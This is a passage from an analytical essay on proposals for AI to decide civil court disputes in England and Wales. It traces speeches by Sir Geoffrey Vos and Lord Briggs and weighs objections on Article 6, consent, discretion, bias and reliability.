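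In the real cases, the claimant with the knee injuries had a total of £3,890, including a tariff sum of £1,390, and the trial judge reduced it to £3,100. A second claimant had £840 from the tariff and £3,000 for other injuries. The same judge reduced that total of £3,840 to £2,800, which was less than the other injuries were worth alone. The Court of Appeal raised the award to £3,500. Of the £700 increase, £200 brought the award up to £3,000, the least allowed under what became the minimum rule. The appeal judges added the other £500 based on their own assessment of the overlap.

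Vos had faced this problem as one of the three Court of Appeal judges in January 2023, when he dissented. He thought that the tariff should cover any suffering the injuries had in common, and that ordinary damages should be added only for the extra suffering caused by the other injury. The Supreme Court preferred the majority's method, which settled the law. Software can now follow the four steps in order, but the size of the deduction remains a matter of opinion in every new claim.

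This weakens Vos's reason for putting damages at the mechanical end of the spectrum, which was that the algorithms would be fairly transparent. An AI that reads the driver's statement and medical report and takes off £500 is not transparent in the same sense as a program that looks up £965, although it could write a paragraph about running and sleepless nights to go with the figure. But a judge may explain a rough and ready deduction in only a sentence or two.

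Looking up the tariff and adding two numbers takes a person about a minute, so automating those steps would save almost no time. A court would save time only by giving the AI the steps that need judgment.

There is still a good case for letting an AI decide claims of this size. A hearing can easily cost more than the few hundred pounds in dispute, and there are many past awards for an AI to learn from. If it gave similar answers in similar cases, it might be fairer than leaving the result to whichever judge was free. The driver's right of appeal would be worth less than Vos implied, because on the ordinary grounds an appeal judge would not normally change a £500 deduction just because £300 seemed better.

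All of this assumes the other side accepts the driver's account. Insurers often argue that a collision was too slow to injure anyone, that the claimant is exaggerating or that the symptoms come from an older injury. A claimant whom the court finds fundamentally dishonest will usually lose the whole claim, including the honest part. Such a finding depends on whom the judge believes, and its consequences are much more serious than the sum in the tariff.

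Lost earnings, Vos's other example of a mechanical calculation, vary in the same way. If the driver has a salary and missed three weeks of work, payslips show the loss. If the driver is self-employed, someone has to estimate which jobs would have come in. In serious injury and medical negligence claims, the award may cover decades of lost earnings and care. Lawyers multiply the yearly loss by a figure from published actuarial tables, but the judge must first decide whether the person will ever work again, what care they will need and how long they are likely to live, on which doctors often disagree.

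## From question to prediction: speeches of 2025 and 2026

In his Blackstone Lecture of November 2024, Vos said he could not tell which decisions should go to machines and which to people. Seventeen months later he told an audience in Edinburgh that machines would inevitably play a part in routine decisions. Over several speeches, his predictions became firmer much faster than his recommendations did.

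### From Durham to Sydney

In *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025), given at Durham University on 15 May, Vos admitted that he had been "perhaps too unequivocal" in saying that people would never accept machines making emotional decisions about their lives. Others had persuaded him that some people might prefer an AI to decide who gets custody of a child, or when a life should end, because it would take the emotion out of the decision. He still doubted that people would accept this easily, but he remembered a school debate in which the prevailing view was that drivers would never put up with speed cameras.

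Speed cameras are a weak comparison for a custody case because a camera measures one number, and a driver who disputes the result can go to court. But speed cameras do show that people's present reluctance is a poor guide to what they will tolerate in twenty years, which was his main point.

Vos spoke at Legal Geek, a legal technology conference in London, on 15 October 2025. In *What a difference a year makes* (2025), he said that "nobody can really tell me why" AI should not assess injury damages. An AI would take a couple of minutes, he said, while a claimant might wait two years for a judge. He also gave three reasons for hesitating about machine-made decisions in general: judicial decisions are the last resort, machines may never fully imitate human empathy, and an AI's answers would reflect the state of knowledge at one moment, which could stop people from developing the law. The last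 reason applies even to injury damages, since the Supreme Court settled the method for mixed whiplash claims only in 2024.

He ended by asking the audience what they wanted human judges to decide in future, and whether a convicted criminal should be able to choose to be sentenced by a machine. He did not answer either question.

By the time he spoke at the Old Bailey on 4 February 2026, Vos was stating assumptions. He listed four in *Justice for all, justice for the accused* (2026):

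1. AI will be far more capable than many people can now imagine, so there is no point in dwelling on its present mistakes.
2. The courts should not spend as much on the most minor disputes as on the most serious.
3. People will actively want machines to decide at least their minor disputes, once they understand how much quicker and cheaper it is.
4. Humans must remain central to final decisions that affect people's lives.

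The third went well beyond his earlier speeches, in which he had mostly argued that people would come to accept machine decisions. He acknowledged that not everyone would agree with the fourth. He also said that economics "may well eventually dictate" the use of many of these technologies.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), a lecture to the Judicial Institute for Scotland in Edinburgh on 30 April 2026, he no longer said "may well". He called it "now inevitable" that basic economics would lead to routine judicial decisions "informed or directed by machines". He said dedicated programs would be able to decide many routine cases as reliably as judges. Courts would at first use them only if the parties agreed, but agreement would "rapidly become automatic" as people saw how much time and money the programs saved.

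Vos's phrase "informed or directed" covers both a judge who reads an AI summary of the papers and a machine that decides the case. Predicting only the first would hardly be controversial, and no litigant would have to lose a human judge. His next sentences, about programs that decide cases, show that he also meant the second.

In *AI in Arbitration*, a speech given in London on 4 June 2026, he said unambiguously that it was inevitable that AI would eventually be "the judicial decision-maker in some fields". He expected arbitration, in which the parties agree to be bound by a private decision-maker, to change more easily than the courts, because the parties can choose whatever decision-maker they like. He thought human caution was the only obstacle and that money would probably overcome it.

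Vos repeated the prediction in Sydney on 18 August, but limited it to some fields "in some places". He said that resisting machine-made judicial decisions was essential to the rule of law unless the parties had given fully informed consent. He thought that even AI that advises judges on case outcomes was probably some way off in common law countries. He expected change to be slow at first and then perhaps accelerate. He gave no date, whereas in 2022 he had looked ahead to 2040.

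### Cost and delay

Vos mainly argues that a machine can decide in minutes, at little or no cost, what a judge decides after months or years. This argument is strongest for claims like the joiner's. The median wait for a small claims trial is 41 weeks, so a claimant owed £4,200 might well accept a somewhat less careful decision to be paid months sooner.

His usual example, injury damages, fits the argument less well. Legal Futures reported a median wait of 54.3 weeks for trials on the larger tracks in the first quarter of 2026, about half the two years he often mentions. Some claimants wait much longer than the median, and the figure excludes the time before they start a claim. But much of that time is spent finding out how well they recover, because neither a human nor a machine can value a neck injury in the third month if it will last eight.

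Vos did not estimate what machine decisions would cost a court. The cost would include building and testing the system, helping people use it and paying judges to hear appeals. The online services that HMCTS built cost more per case than planned, at least while they were unfinished.

It is also unclear why economics would make the change inevitable in the courts. Arbitrators have to compete because commercial parties can take their disputes to a cheaper one, but the café owner cannot choose another County Court. The financial pressure on courts comes through the government's budget, and governments have often responded by letting people wait. A minister can keep doing that without passing a controversial law.

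### Reliability

Vos told the London audience that AI judges were inevitable because their decisions would be reliable as well as cheaper and quicker. His prediction depends on that reliability, which had not yet been shown. In the same speech he said that nobody had yet created the models needed to decide particular kinds of dispute, or tested them for reliability and bias. In Sydney he said this was true in most countries.

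He had good reasons to be optimistic about the technology. In Edinburgh he recalled that for a year or two after ChatGPT appeared, sceptics had said AI would never be useful to lawyers or stop inventing cases. He said they had already turned out to be largely wrong. He also thought it illogical to demand a higher standard of machines than of people, who also make mistakes and have biases.

Birss had been more cautious in remarks made before the summer of 2025, which Local Government Lawyer quoted. He could imagine that an AI able to absorb far more data than a judge might one day make better decisions. He did not think the technology was "anywhere near that yet", but he would not bet against it getting there before long.

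Vos said in Durham that judges often have discretion, and that two of them can properly reach different results on the same facts. This would be a problem even for a tested model. A claim that a machine is "as reliable" as a judge could mean that it agrees with judges as often as they agree with one another, or that its decisions survive appeal as often as theirs. Vos did not specify which he meant.

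### What younger people expect

In Edinburgh, Vos spent longer on younger people's attitudes than on any other part of his argument. He said they do not think justice has to come from "ageing humans" in dusty courtrooms, and do not share many lawyers' hostility to machine-made decisions. He said they have less patience with formality and care more about getting a solution. He did not expect them to grow out of this, since people who grew up with Facebook have kept using it.

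The only research he cited in this part of the lecture was a survey of where people in the UK get their news, which does not cover whom they would trust to settle a dispute. People who are impatient with courts may also want a quick decision from a person, such as an ombudsman or a judge on a video call. A young tenant who hates forms, for example, may still want to explain to a person why the rent was late.

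Vos warned that machine-made decisions would probably cause a lot of dissatisfaction unless courts introduced them carefully and with people's consent. A machine can decide in seconds, but the loser may take days or months to accept the decision, and he thought people would still need human lawyers to help them do so.

### eBay again

eBay has been the standard example since Susskind's group used it in 2015. In February 2026 Vos said that eBay claims to resolve 60 million disputes a year and promises to settle each within 48 hours at no cost. In June and August the time was 24 hours, and in Sydney he added that, "we are told", 90% of these disputes involve no human intervention.

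Susskind's group gave the same figure of about 60 million eleven years earlier, so it is probably not a recent count. The 90% is also hard to interpret, because software can close a dispute without staff by prompting the seller to offer a refund or by checking whether the courier recorded a delivery, and neither requires working out who is telling the truth. A buyer in England who loses on eBay can still sue the seller. Vos himself thinks this last resort distinguishes a court's decision from a company's.

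At the Old Bailey he used the example to argue only that the courts should pay attention if millions of people are content with eBay. That seems right, because people will use a free and fast process for disputes over small purchases and don't insist on a judge.

### The "tsunami"

These arguments would apply even if the number of claims stayed the same, but Vos and Briggs both expect it to rise because of AI. Vos explained at the Old Bailey that the cost and scarcity of lawyers used to limit the number of claims. Now a person can give a chatbot a mass of documents and get an arguable legal claim for free.

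Briggs predicted a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims in the speech he gave in Oxford in May 2026. Briggs explained why he thought the courts could not absorb it by hiring more people:

1. An AI can advise on a claim and draft it in seconds, but court staff and judges take far longer just to read it and respond, before anyone decides it.
2. Ten years ago the civil courts made a surplus of about £100 million a year, which could have paid for more staff and judges. The pandemic wiped out the surplus, so taxpayers would have to pay.
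3. Taxpayers probably won't want to, and the backlog of criminal cases will come first in any case.
4. The courts should not raise fees to keep claims out. He cited the *Unison* case of 2017, in which the Supreme Court struck down employment tribunal fees because they prevented people from bringing claims.
5. AI that only summarises papers or does research will speed up the work of judges, but by nowhere near enough.

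Briggs therefore thought AI would inevitably have to "come to the rescue" of staff and judges. He left the question of whether it should replace judges to the public, but said that human judges had a "mainly irreplaceable" role which AI would not equal any time soon, if ever.

His argument leaves out a cheaper remedy, the automated triage he proposed in 2016. Under that system, a chatbot could help the joiner answer the court's questions but could not turn the answers into forty pages of legal argument. Birss has suggested a similar restriction for the existing system, a strict limit on how many pages people can use to state their case, to help judges struggling with claims that litigants in person have drafted with AI (Rose, *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case*, 2026).

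Judges disagree about whether these documents are a burden. Lady Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, told lawmakers that some judges find AI makes the papers of people without lawyers easier to follow (Austin, 2026, *Justice Carr Says AI Helps Judges Digest Lawyerless Filings*). Vos told his Sydney audience that colleagues had found the documents generally better than before. He mentioned a Times report that AI was encouraging a "kitchen sink" approach to employment claims, and said he recognised that approach from his own practice as a barrister, which ended 17 years ago.

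### Has it started?

The evidence that AI is already increasing the number of claims is weak. Vos suggested in December 2025 that AI might explain a recent rise in the County Court. According to Rose, claims in April to June 2026 were 11% higher than a year earlier. But claims first passed 500,000 a quarter in early 2017, years before chatbots could write them. The Ministry of Justice thinks the latest increase is probably due to parking claims, which parking companies could already produce in bulk without AI.

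Employment tribunals received 28% more claims from individuals in April to June 2026 than a year earlier, and had about 70,000 open at the end of June. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reported that judges said the evidence that AI was making claims more complex was anecdotal.

Defences may matter more than claims, because undefended claims take up almost no judge's time. If free help from AI had raised the share of claims that defendants dispute from about 14% to 20%, and the number of claims had stayed the same, the courts would have had about 32,000 more disputed claims in April to June 2026.

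There may be a first sign of this in the Law Gazette's report that defended claims rose by 15% in the year to that quarter, faster than claims as a whole, while trials fell by 10%. The rise amounts to about 11,000 extra disputes a quarter. If the usual proportion go to trial, courts that held only 12,000 trials will need to hold around 1,700 more each quarter. The figures do not show how many of those defendants used AI, so they support Briggs's worry about capacity better than his explanation for it.

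### The disputes that judges have named

Like Vos and Briggs, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, has suggested which disputes an AI might decide. She told a London conference that there was "definitely scope" for AI in decision-making, and that it could decide straightforward cases such as traffic or parking disputes, according to *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases* (Janes, 2026).

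| Dispute | Who raised it | How far they went |
|---|---|---|
| Damages for personal injury | Vos, repeatedly since 2024 | Predicted that claimants may well prefer a machine |
| Damages for medical negligence | Vos, August 2026 | Predicted as a possible starting point |
| Share valuations in disputes with minority shareholders | Vos, August 2026 | Predicted as a possible starting point |
| Small disputes at first instance | Vos, June and August 2026 | Predicted that people will probably accept AI on grounds of cost |
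| The sale of a second-hand kettle on eBay | Briggs, May 2026 | Guessed that the average taxpayer may be happy with a robot |
| Traffic and parking | Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, June 2026 | Said that AI could decide straightforward cases |
| Property disputes | Vos, December 2025 | Sure that many could be suitable |
| Whether people can stay in their home | Vos, December 2025 | Asked whether society would want it |

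The closest thing to a recommendation for AI-made decisions came from Le Club des Juristes, a French legal think tank. Vos said in Edinburgh that its recent report had strengthened his views on injury damages. The passage he quoted recommends only that courts consider algorithmic systems, including AI, for compensation claims, not that AI decide them.

Disputes are on the list for two different reasons. The kettle dispute is there because too little money is at stake to justify a judge's time. Share valuations are there because Vos regards them as largely a matter of calculation, although they can involve very large sums.

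If someone who owns 30% of a family company persuades a court that the majority treated them unfairly, the court will usually order the majority to buy the shares at a price the court sets. For a company that makes £400,000 a year, a valuer who thinks a buyer would pay four times the profit would value the stake at £480,000. Another who thinks a buyer would pay six times the profit would value it at £720,000. The majority may argue for a discount because a 30% stake gives little control, and a 40% discount on the lower figure would leave £288,000. Whether the court applies a discount depends partly on whether the owners ran the company like a partnership, which they may well dispute. The court's main task is to choose between these assumptions, since the arithmetic is easy.

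Parking disputes are better candidates in some ways, because the sums are small, the cases are similar, and much of the evidence consists of photographs and payment records. The argument from consent is weaker, however. A parking company that issues thousands of claims would welcome a machine that decided them in minutes, but the driver did not choose to go to court.

### Who should decide whether people keep their home?

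Vos raised the hardest of these questions on 4 December 2025 in *Innovations in the Housing Sector* (2025), a speech to the Housing Law Practitioners' Association. He said he was sure that many property disputes "could be amenable to machine-made decision-making". He said that whether society would want a machine to decide if people could stay in their homes was a matter for future discussion, but a more urgent one than many people imagined. He did not propose letting machines make that decision or suggest what the answer should be.

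Part of the urgency came from the Renters' Rights Act 2025, which was about to stop landlords evicting tenants without giving a reason. Vos expected this to lead to more contested possession cases. He also expected many more tenants to challenge rent increases at the First-tier Tribunal, because a challenged increase takes effect only when the tribunal decides, and the tribunal cannot set a higher rent than the landlord asked for. Even a tenant with a hopeless case therefore gains by applying, and gains more the longer the tribunal takes.

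Rent increases might be a good test for AI, although Vos did not suggest them. The tribunal compares the rent with what similar homes cost, and a quick decision would remove the benefit of delay. Deciding whether an eviction is reasonable takes more than comparing figures. Without making that decision, an AI could check the rent account, which Vos thinks is an ideal task for AI, and help tenants explain their defence.

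Briggs guessed that most people would, for now, want a human to decide any case that threatened their home, liberty, access to their children or financial survival. He drew on discussions during his review of the courts ten years earlier, so the evidence is old, and both men expect these attitudes to change.

### Vos on the need for legislation

Although Vos has spoken of this change as inevitable, he has consistently said that the courts cannot make it themselves. He told both the London and Sydney audiences that the right to a human decision is "deeply entrenched in our constitutional settlement", and said in Sydney that changing it would "incontrovertibly" take legislation. He expected this to be slow, with serious disagreement about what to change and whether people should always keep a final appeal to a human judge. He also doubts whether an AI could ever meet the requirements of Article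 6.

In Edinburgh he said people should give up a human decision only "with their eyes open", by informed consent, and after Parliament had changed the law following a careful debate. Even a scheme for willing parties would therefore need legislation first. He has not asked ministers to introduce AI judges by any date.

The prediction therefore depends on what Parliament does. In Durham, Vos said he was assuming that some legislatures would at some stage approve some form of machine involvement in judicial decisions. That is a reasonable assumption about legislatures worldwide, but it does not make the change inevitable in England and Wales.

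### What ministers have said

Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, came closest to Vos's position in a speech to the International Bar Association in Toronto in November 2025. Asking whether AI could decide cases, she answered "Technically yes", but said the real question was whether it should and what people might lose if it did. The Law Gazette quoted her as saying that AI decisions might become the norm, perhaps not in three years but in ten. The Law Society of Ireland's *British minister wants debate on AI judgments* (2025) reported her view that the government must start to consider how and when courts should use AI to make decisions. She said she did not have all the answers.

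Since then ministers have mostly talked about using AI to assist people. Asked in Parliament about listing (the scheduling of hearings), Sackman said in March 2026 that HMCTS was testing AI tools in a way that kept humans accountable (Parallel Parliament, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, 2026). In June David Lammy, then Deputy Prime Minister, announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes (Computer Weekly, *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*, 2026). In a pilot, the tools would analyse case papers, do legal research and identify cases ready for trial (Scottish Legal News, *England*).

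On 15 September 2026 Sackman told City lawyers that she did not want their firms to use the latest AI and then find the courts "stuck in the analogue age". *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* (Rose, 2026) reports that her examples were transcription and tools that summarise cases for judges, and that she also asked whether AI could direct people to human legal advice. It contains nothing about AI deciding cases.

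The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, also commits the judiciary to AI that will "support but not replace" judicial decisions. Birss issued it a month before he succeeded Vos as Master of the Rolls. According to Rose, the question Birss wants to work on in that role is how to keep civil justice accessible to individuals and small businesses.

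Alex Norris, now Lord Chancellor, spoke to the Bar Council on 14 November about a possible National Legal Service that would bring legal aid and advice together. He wanted to build a case for investment at the spending review expected in 2027, and to use new technology to get people the right support at the right time, according to *Lord Chancellor outlines ambition for National Legal Service* (Rose, 2026). A government bill to let AI decide civil cases would probably have to come from his department, but neither he nor Sackman appears to have announced any work on one.

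## The objections and the replies

Judges have made most of the arguments against AI judges in England and Wales. Many of these arguments came from Vos, who often predicted machine decisions and gave reasons to resist them in the same speech. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which cases a machine might decide, and on what conditions. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, is an exception. He thinks AI is useful for summarising large volumes of material but should never replace human judges, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

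### Whether an AI can be a tribunal

If an AI cannot be an "independent and impartial tribunal" under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a court that imposed an AI's decision on an unwilling party would breach the Convention. Parliament could still authorise AI judges, because British courts must apply an Act even if they declare it incompatible with the Convention. But the losing party could then take the UK to the European Court of Human Rights.

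In November 2024 Vos doubted that Article 6 would be much of an obstacle, partly because a tribunal might still count as independent if a human judge made the decision with advice from an AI. Six months later, in Durham, he argued that an AI is probably not an independent and impartial tribunal. He said a machine can imitate independence, but its programming and training always determine its response. He accepted that upbringing and education shape human judges too, but thought the words of Article 6 allow for those human differences. He saw the crucial difference as machines' lack of emotions, which means they cannot show mercy or sympathy, or "laugh or cry".

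The Strasbourg court's tests do not support the part of this argument about emotion. The court judges a tribunal's independence by how its members are appointed, how long they serve and what protects them from outside pressure, as it did in *Campbell and Fell v United Kingdom* (1984). A judge can also be impartial in a dispute over a parking charge without feeling anything about it.

Under those tests, a harder question for an AI is who can change it. A ministry that bought an AI system could update or replace it between cases, whereas a minister cannot retrain a district judge who keeps finding for tenants. In her lecture *Without Fear or Favour* (Sharp, 2026), Dame Victoria Sharp, then President of the King's Bench Division of the High Court, raised a similar concern about AI that assists judges. According to Rozenberg, in *Intelligence v Independence*, she said a model that the executive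 procures may reflect the executive's priorities "without impropriety". In *Ástráðsson v Iceland* (2020), the Strasbourg court said that the very idea of a tribunal implies judges chosen on merit, but that case concerned irregular appointments of human judges, so it does not settle the matter for AI.

Vos has left open whether an AI sitting alone is a tribunal. He said in Durham that he could see both sides, and in Edinburgh he called the question "massively difficult". In Sydney, in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (Vos, 2026), he acknowledged that some people disagree with him but did not name them. No English court has ruled on the question. The better view seems to be that an AI sitting alone is not a tribunal, mainly because of who controls it.

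Vos also worried that, if this is right, judges might breach Article 6 whenever machine learning informs their decisions, and that the article might therefore need softening. That probably goes too far, because judges have long relied on other people's summaries and research, and a judge is still the tribunal as long as they really make the decision.

### Consent, or a human court above the machine

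In a speech to a conference on AI and the legal profession, Lord Sales, the Deputy President of the Supreme Court, suggested two ways to use AI without breaching Article 6. Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reported that the first was consent. The parties might agree to have AI decide a particular class of dispute, and the case law already recognises that people can waive their Article 6 rights if they do so voluntarily and are properly informed.

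Vos relies on consent too, but he had earlier said in the Blackstone Lecture that requiring consent to automated decisions would serve "no practical purpose", because companies and governments could obtain it as routinely as websites obtain consent to cookies. By 2026 he was describing "fully informed" consent as essential to the rule of law. He has not explained how a court would ensure people were fully informed. In February 2026 he said that when people should be able to consent was among the questions society needs to answer quickly, according to New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026).

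The Strasbourg court asks whether a person who gave up a right had a real choice. In *Mutu and Pechstein v Switzerland* (2018), it held that the speed skater Claudia Pechstein had not freely accepted arbitration, because her only alternative was to stop competing professionally. A joiner who can choose between an AI's decision this week and a judge's in 41 weeks has a freer choice than she had. But if ministers let the wait for a judge grow to two or three years, the choice would be harder to call free.

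Requiring both sides to consent also has a practical weakness. A café owner who knows he owes the money gains from delay, so he would refuse the AI and wait for a judge. A voluntary scheme would therefore tend to miss the claims where speed would help the claimant most.

Sales also suggested that AI could decide cases at first instance, subject to review by a human court. He pointed out that the Strasbourg court already accepts decisions by specialist administrators if judges supervise them properly. He thought this might suit regulatory, planning or welfare decisions, and described low-value civil disputes as another "possible field of experimentation", but he saw serious criminal cases as plainly different.

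The Strasbourg cases support him more on planning than on the joiner's claim. In *Bryan v United Kingdom* (1995), a planning inspector was not independent of the government, but the Strasbourg court accepted the system because the High Court could review his decision on points of law. In *Tsfayo v United Kingdom* (2006), a board that included councillors had refused a woman's claim for backdated housing benefit because it did not believe her reason for claiming late. The Strasbourg court found a breach because the issue was a simple question of fact that needed no expertise, and the High Court could not hear her evidence and decide for itself whether to believe her.

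The councillors in *Tsfayo* belonged to the council that would have had to pay, which made their position worse than that of an AI with no stake in the result. Otherwise the joiner's case looks much more like Tsfayo's than like a planning dispute. The Strasbourg court also generally expects an ordinary court to meet Article 6 at first instance, not to rely on a later appeal to put things right, as it held in a criminal case, *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984). For small claims, Sales's model would probably need a human court that could hear the witnesses again.

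Welfare decisions would be an easier case for AI. An official already makes the first decision on a benefit claim, and the claimant can appeal to an independent tribunal that looks at the facts afresh. An AI would replace that official, whereas in the County Court it would replace the judge.

### Discretion and mercy

Many questions that judges decide have more than one acceptable answer. Vos's examples in Durham were sentencing and relief from sanctions, in which a civil judge decides whether to excuse a party who has missed a deadline or broken a rule. In 2022 he had used a short extension of time as his example of a decision minor enough for a machine, but extensions of time are closely related to relief from sanctions. A judge deciding whether to excuse a late defence has to ask why it was late and what harm the delay did to the other side.

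An AI would not necessarily decide such questions badly. If any award between £2,500 and £3,465 for a driver's neck and knee injuries would be lawful, an AI that always chose a figure in that range would do as well as a judge and might be more consistent. The better objection is about authority. It matters little who works out the answer when the law allows only one, but whoever chooses among several lawful answers exercises power over two people. The law currently gives that power to a judge who has sworn an oath and can explain the choice to them.

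This argument would also still hold if AI improved, unlike the claim that machines lack judgement. Richard Susskind, who proposed the online court in 2015, argued in September 2026 that lawyers are wrong to think the need for human judgement will protect them from AI (Rose, 2026, *Susskind*). His argument was about lawyers, but judges who rely on the same defence have the same problem if AI improves.

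Briggs also said that judges dispense "justice, equity and mercy", and that humans are arguably better than robots at the last two and, for the moment, at reasoning. Mercy plays a small part in a claim for money. A district judge cannot cancel the café owner's debt because the café is struggling, though the judge can let him pay in instalments. A judge has much more room for mercy in a possession claim, where suspending the order may let a family keep its home. The argument from mercy is therefore strong against AI decisions on eviction but weak against AI decisions on money claims.

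Vos suggested that in cases involving children or the end of a life, whether the court reached the right answer may matter less than whether society accepts the outcome and empathises with it. Public acceptance is less of an issue in the café dispute, because few people outside it will have a view on what the owner should pay.

The usual reply to all these objections is that much small litigation involves no discretion or mercy, only a few facts and settled law. A typical parking claim may depend on whether the driver overstayed and whether the signs were clear. This is true of many cases, but even a few facts can be hard to establish. In the joiner's claim, the first question is what the parties agreed, and they remember it differently.

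Easily made fakes may make disputes about facts harder to decide. Sharp warned that anyone with a smartphone may now be able to produce a forged email chain, a synthetic voicemail or a manipulated CCTV clip, and that people may also dismiss genuine recordings as fake. In 2022 Vos expected digital records to remove most disputes about facts by 2040. If litigants can forge the records, or plausibly claim that the other side did, somebody will still have to decide whom to believe. Human judges are not especially good at spotting forgeries either, but they can order a party to produce the phone that a message or recording came from, so an AI that decided on uploaded documents alone would be easier to fool.

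### How the law develops

Vos warned in Durham that the law might stop developing if machines made all the decisions. Two machines might reach opposite answers to an open legal question, and experiments in some countries had found that machines can give equally compelling reasons for either result. In April 2026, at a conference of law teachers in Exeter, he predicted in *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age* (Vos, 2026) that humans would remain crucial to the development of legal principles, and that machines would probably not be able to develop the law for humanity's benefit as human judges can.

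This objection is weak if AI decides only small claims. County Court decisions do not bind other courts, and the judges who develop the law sit in the High Court and above. Human judges in the Court of Appeal could continue to develop the law while AI decided disputes over shelves and parking.

But the higher courts depend on the lower ones for cases. *Hassam v Rabot*, which settled how to value mixed whiplash injuries, began as two modest injury claims before a district judge. It reached the Supreme Court because the parties disputed his method and somebody was willing to pay for the appeals. If an AI applied one method to every claim, nobody would see two judges disagreeing about it, and a doubtful method could last for years before anyone challenged it. A legal duty to send new questions to a human judge would help, if the AI could recognise them.

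The Judicial College Guidelines for injury damages draw on past awards, so if an AI set most awards, the next edition would largely be based on the AI's own figures. The ranges might keep up with inflation but would no longer reflect changes in judges' views of how serious an injury is.

### The last resort

Vos distinguishes AI judges from the machine decisions that people already accept from the government. He said in Edinburgh that the government may use AI to work out a pension, but a person can challenge the figure in court, whereas a final judicial decision is the "last chance to assert your rights". In Durham he called judicial decisions "the end of the road".

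He saw the difficulty with this himself. If the loser can appeal to a human judge, the AI's decision is no longer final, and many people will ask why AI should not take the routine decisions. In Exeter he said he could not envisage a time when human judges would lose the right to make the final decision in the most difficult and consequential cases.

The reply works only if the appeal covers the loser's complaint. Ordinary appeals seldom reopen findings of fact, so the AI's decision about which witness to believe would usually be final, and that is often the only question in a small claim. An appeal with a full rehearing would meet the objection, but it would use some of the judges' time that the AI was supposed to save.

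A low number of appeals would not show that the AI was deciding well. In Exeter, Vos recalled the irritable and perhaps even unjust judges of the past, whose erratic decisions probably led to no more appeals than more reliable judges' decisions do today. He meant that people's confidence in the system matters as well as the result. His comparison also implies that people put up with bad decisions, particularly when the sum is small and appealing is a nuisance.

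### Reasons and bias

A judge has to give reasons so that the loser knows why they lost and an appeal court can check the decision. Sharp argued in her 2026 lecture that an explanation an AI generates after the event is "not necessarily the reason for the original output". Sharp (2025) had already warned in *The Mayflower Lecture 2025* that opaque "black box" processes could, without proper regulation, undermine the values that make the law legitimate. Vos agreed in part. In Durham he said that people can track the outcomes of machine decisions but will find it increasingly difficult to check the method or to know how the system was trained and its bias reduced.

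Nobody can inspect a human judge's mind either. A district judge may form a view of a witness in the first five minutes and find the reasons later. The law deals with this by holding judges to the reasons they give. An appeal court could do the same with an AI, but reasons would be a poorer safeguard if the system could write an equally persuasive judgment for the other side.

A court could give an AI the papers in the joiner's case a hundred times, swapping the names or changing the order of the evidence, to see whether the result stayed the same. A judge could not be tested this way, but for an AI such tests would probably be better evidence of fairness than its written reasons.

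Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, describes his approach to AI as "relatively conservative" and has made one of the most complete lists of its faults. Vos summarised the list in Sydney and replied to several of the points. Bell's list came from a lecture on company directors, and Vos was defending AI as a tool for lawyers and judges, so neither was discussing machine-made decisions at that point. The last column of the table covers what would change if an AI decided the case.

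| Bell's concern | Vos's reply | If the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases and facts | A human must check everything before using it | Nobody checks, unless the court adds a reviewer |
| Poor training data and built-in bias | Humans are biased too, and should be aware of both kinds | One system's bias affects every case it decides |
| Confidentiality and privacy | Largely a human problem; users should keep private material out of public chatbots | The court would need a secure system of its own |
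| Cyber-security | A universal problem of living online | An attacker might change results as well as read the papers |
| Confident answers that the AI changes when challenged | No specific reply, except that the models are improving fast | The more persistent party might win |
| Users who do not know how the system works | Lawyers and judges need to understand it | Most litigants could not be expected to |

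Vos's answer on invented cases is convincing when a barrister uses AI, because the barrister can look up a citation and is to blame for not doing so. But it fails for decisions made by a machine, because no human is there to check them. His general point, that critics overlook how quickly AI is improving, is stronger.

Vos's reply on bias is a good answer to anyone who demands a perfectly neutral machine, but Sharp was concerned about where the bias comes from. She said that a model trained on historic legal material may reproduce historic inequities, and that one optimised for speed and settlement may give too little weight to a public hearing.

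Scale also matters. If one AI decided all of the nearly 40,000 small claims that go to trial each year and wrongly ruled against people who write poor English in 2% of cases, it would produce nearly 800 unfair results a year, all against the same group. Hundreds of human judges may produce more unfair results, but their prejudices differ and some will cancel out. On the other hand, a court that found the fault in the AI could correct it everywhere at once, which training could not do with hundreds of judges. The comparison therefore depends on whether anyone is checking for the fault.

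### The democratic question

Briggs argues that the public, not judges, should decide which disputes AI may settle. He guesses that people may accept a robot judge in a dispute over a second-hand kettle but not in one over their home or children, though he describes the line between the two kinds of case as hard to define and likely to move.

In the meantime, he wants judges to work out which human qualities no machine can replace and to "sell them to the public", who pay for the courts. He also wants complete transparency about how far AI is helping or replacing judges, so that what happens behind the scenes matches what people expect. If an AI planned the work, reached a view and wrote the first draft, and the judge only approved it, he doubts that litigants would be getting the human judge they thought they had.

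Such a large change does seem to need public consent, but Briggs treats the public and taxpayers almost as if they were the same people as litigants. Most taxpayers will never face eviction. They might vote for a cheaper way of deciding possession claims, and the tenants who lost their human judge would be a small minority. Article 6 exists partly to protect people in that position, so majority support for AI judges would not be enough to answer the legal objection.

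Briggs's line would also be difficult to draw in practice, because a sum that is trivial to one person can ruin another. A rule based on the value of the claim would send a £4,200 claim to a machine whether it came from the joiner or a multinational. A rule based on how much the loss would hurt each party would be fairer, but someone would have to examine the parties' finances before deciding who should hear the case.

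### Who owns the machine

Briggs also objected to the companies that would supply the AI. Judges swear to act without fear or favour, and lawyers answer to professional regulators, but the AI platforms belong to a few large corporations, mostly American. The UK does not regulate these corporations and cannot expect loyalty from them. Briggs said they "are just there to make money".

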